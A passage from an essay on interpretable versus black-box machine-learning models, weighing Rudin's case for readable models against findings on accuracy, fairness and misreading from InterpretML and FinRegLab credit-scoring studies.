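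The first part of her argument applies best to LIME and surrogate models. A SHAP value can exactly describe how a prediction differs from a baseline, but a rejected applicant usually wants to know something else.

Evidence on accuracy partly supports Rudin. In Kaur and colleagues' altered census data, InterpretML's additive model correctly predicted 90.7 percent of test cases and LightGBM 90.4 percent. The result comes from only one dataset, and five of the six researchers worked at Microsoft, which develops InterpretML. But they were comparing the tools' usability, not trying to show that one model predicted better.

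The FinRegLab study found a larger gap. Blattner and colleagues measured how often each model gave a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. The figure was 82.0 percent for the logistic regression and 87.1 percent for XGBoost. Part of the gap may come from the data, since the logistic regression had 44 features and XGBoost had 652.

A more carefully designed simple model can recover some of that accuracy. One company in the study submitted a model with only 20 features, designed to be easier to interpret. Blattner and colleagues concealed which score belonged to which company, but the lowest of the six companies' scores was 84.4 percent, so the 20-feature model closed at least 47 percent of the gap between the logistic regression and XGBoost. But its method was proprietary, so a rejected applicant might still be unable to inspect it.

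For a large lender, a loss of two or three percentage points could still mean more bad loans or more refusals of people who would have repaid. Blattner and colleagues also found that complex models generally did better than simple ones on measures of disparity between groups, so a readable model may be less fair. They warn that their models had not gone through the repeated testing and revision that lenders normally carry out, and that the results may not apply to models in use.

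People can also misread readable models. In Kaur and colleagues' survey, participants using the additive model read the charts more accurately than SHAP users, with less mental effort, and were more sceptical of the model when the feature names had been rearranged. But one of the 11 people observed in person, who was using the additive model, saw that age 38 had the strongest positive effect on income, admitted not knowing why, and concluded that it made sense.

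Toolkits also serve people who must explain a black box that is already in use or belongs to another company, and a readable model doesn't help them. InterpretML's developers kept offering LIME and KernelSHAP even though they had an accurate, readable alternative of their own and promoted it, so a lack of alternatives can't explain their decision.
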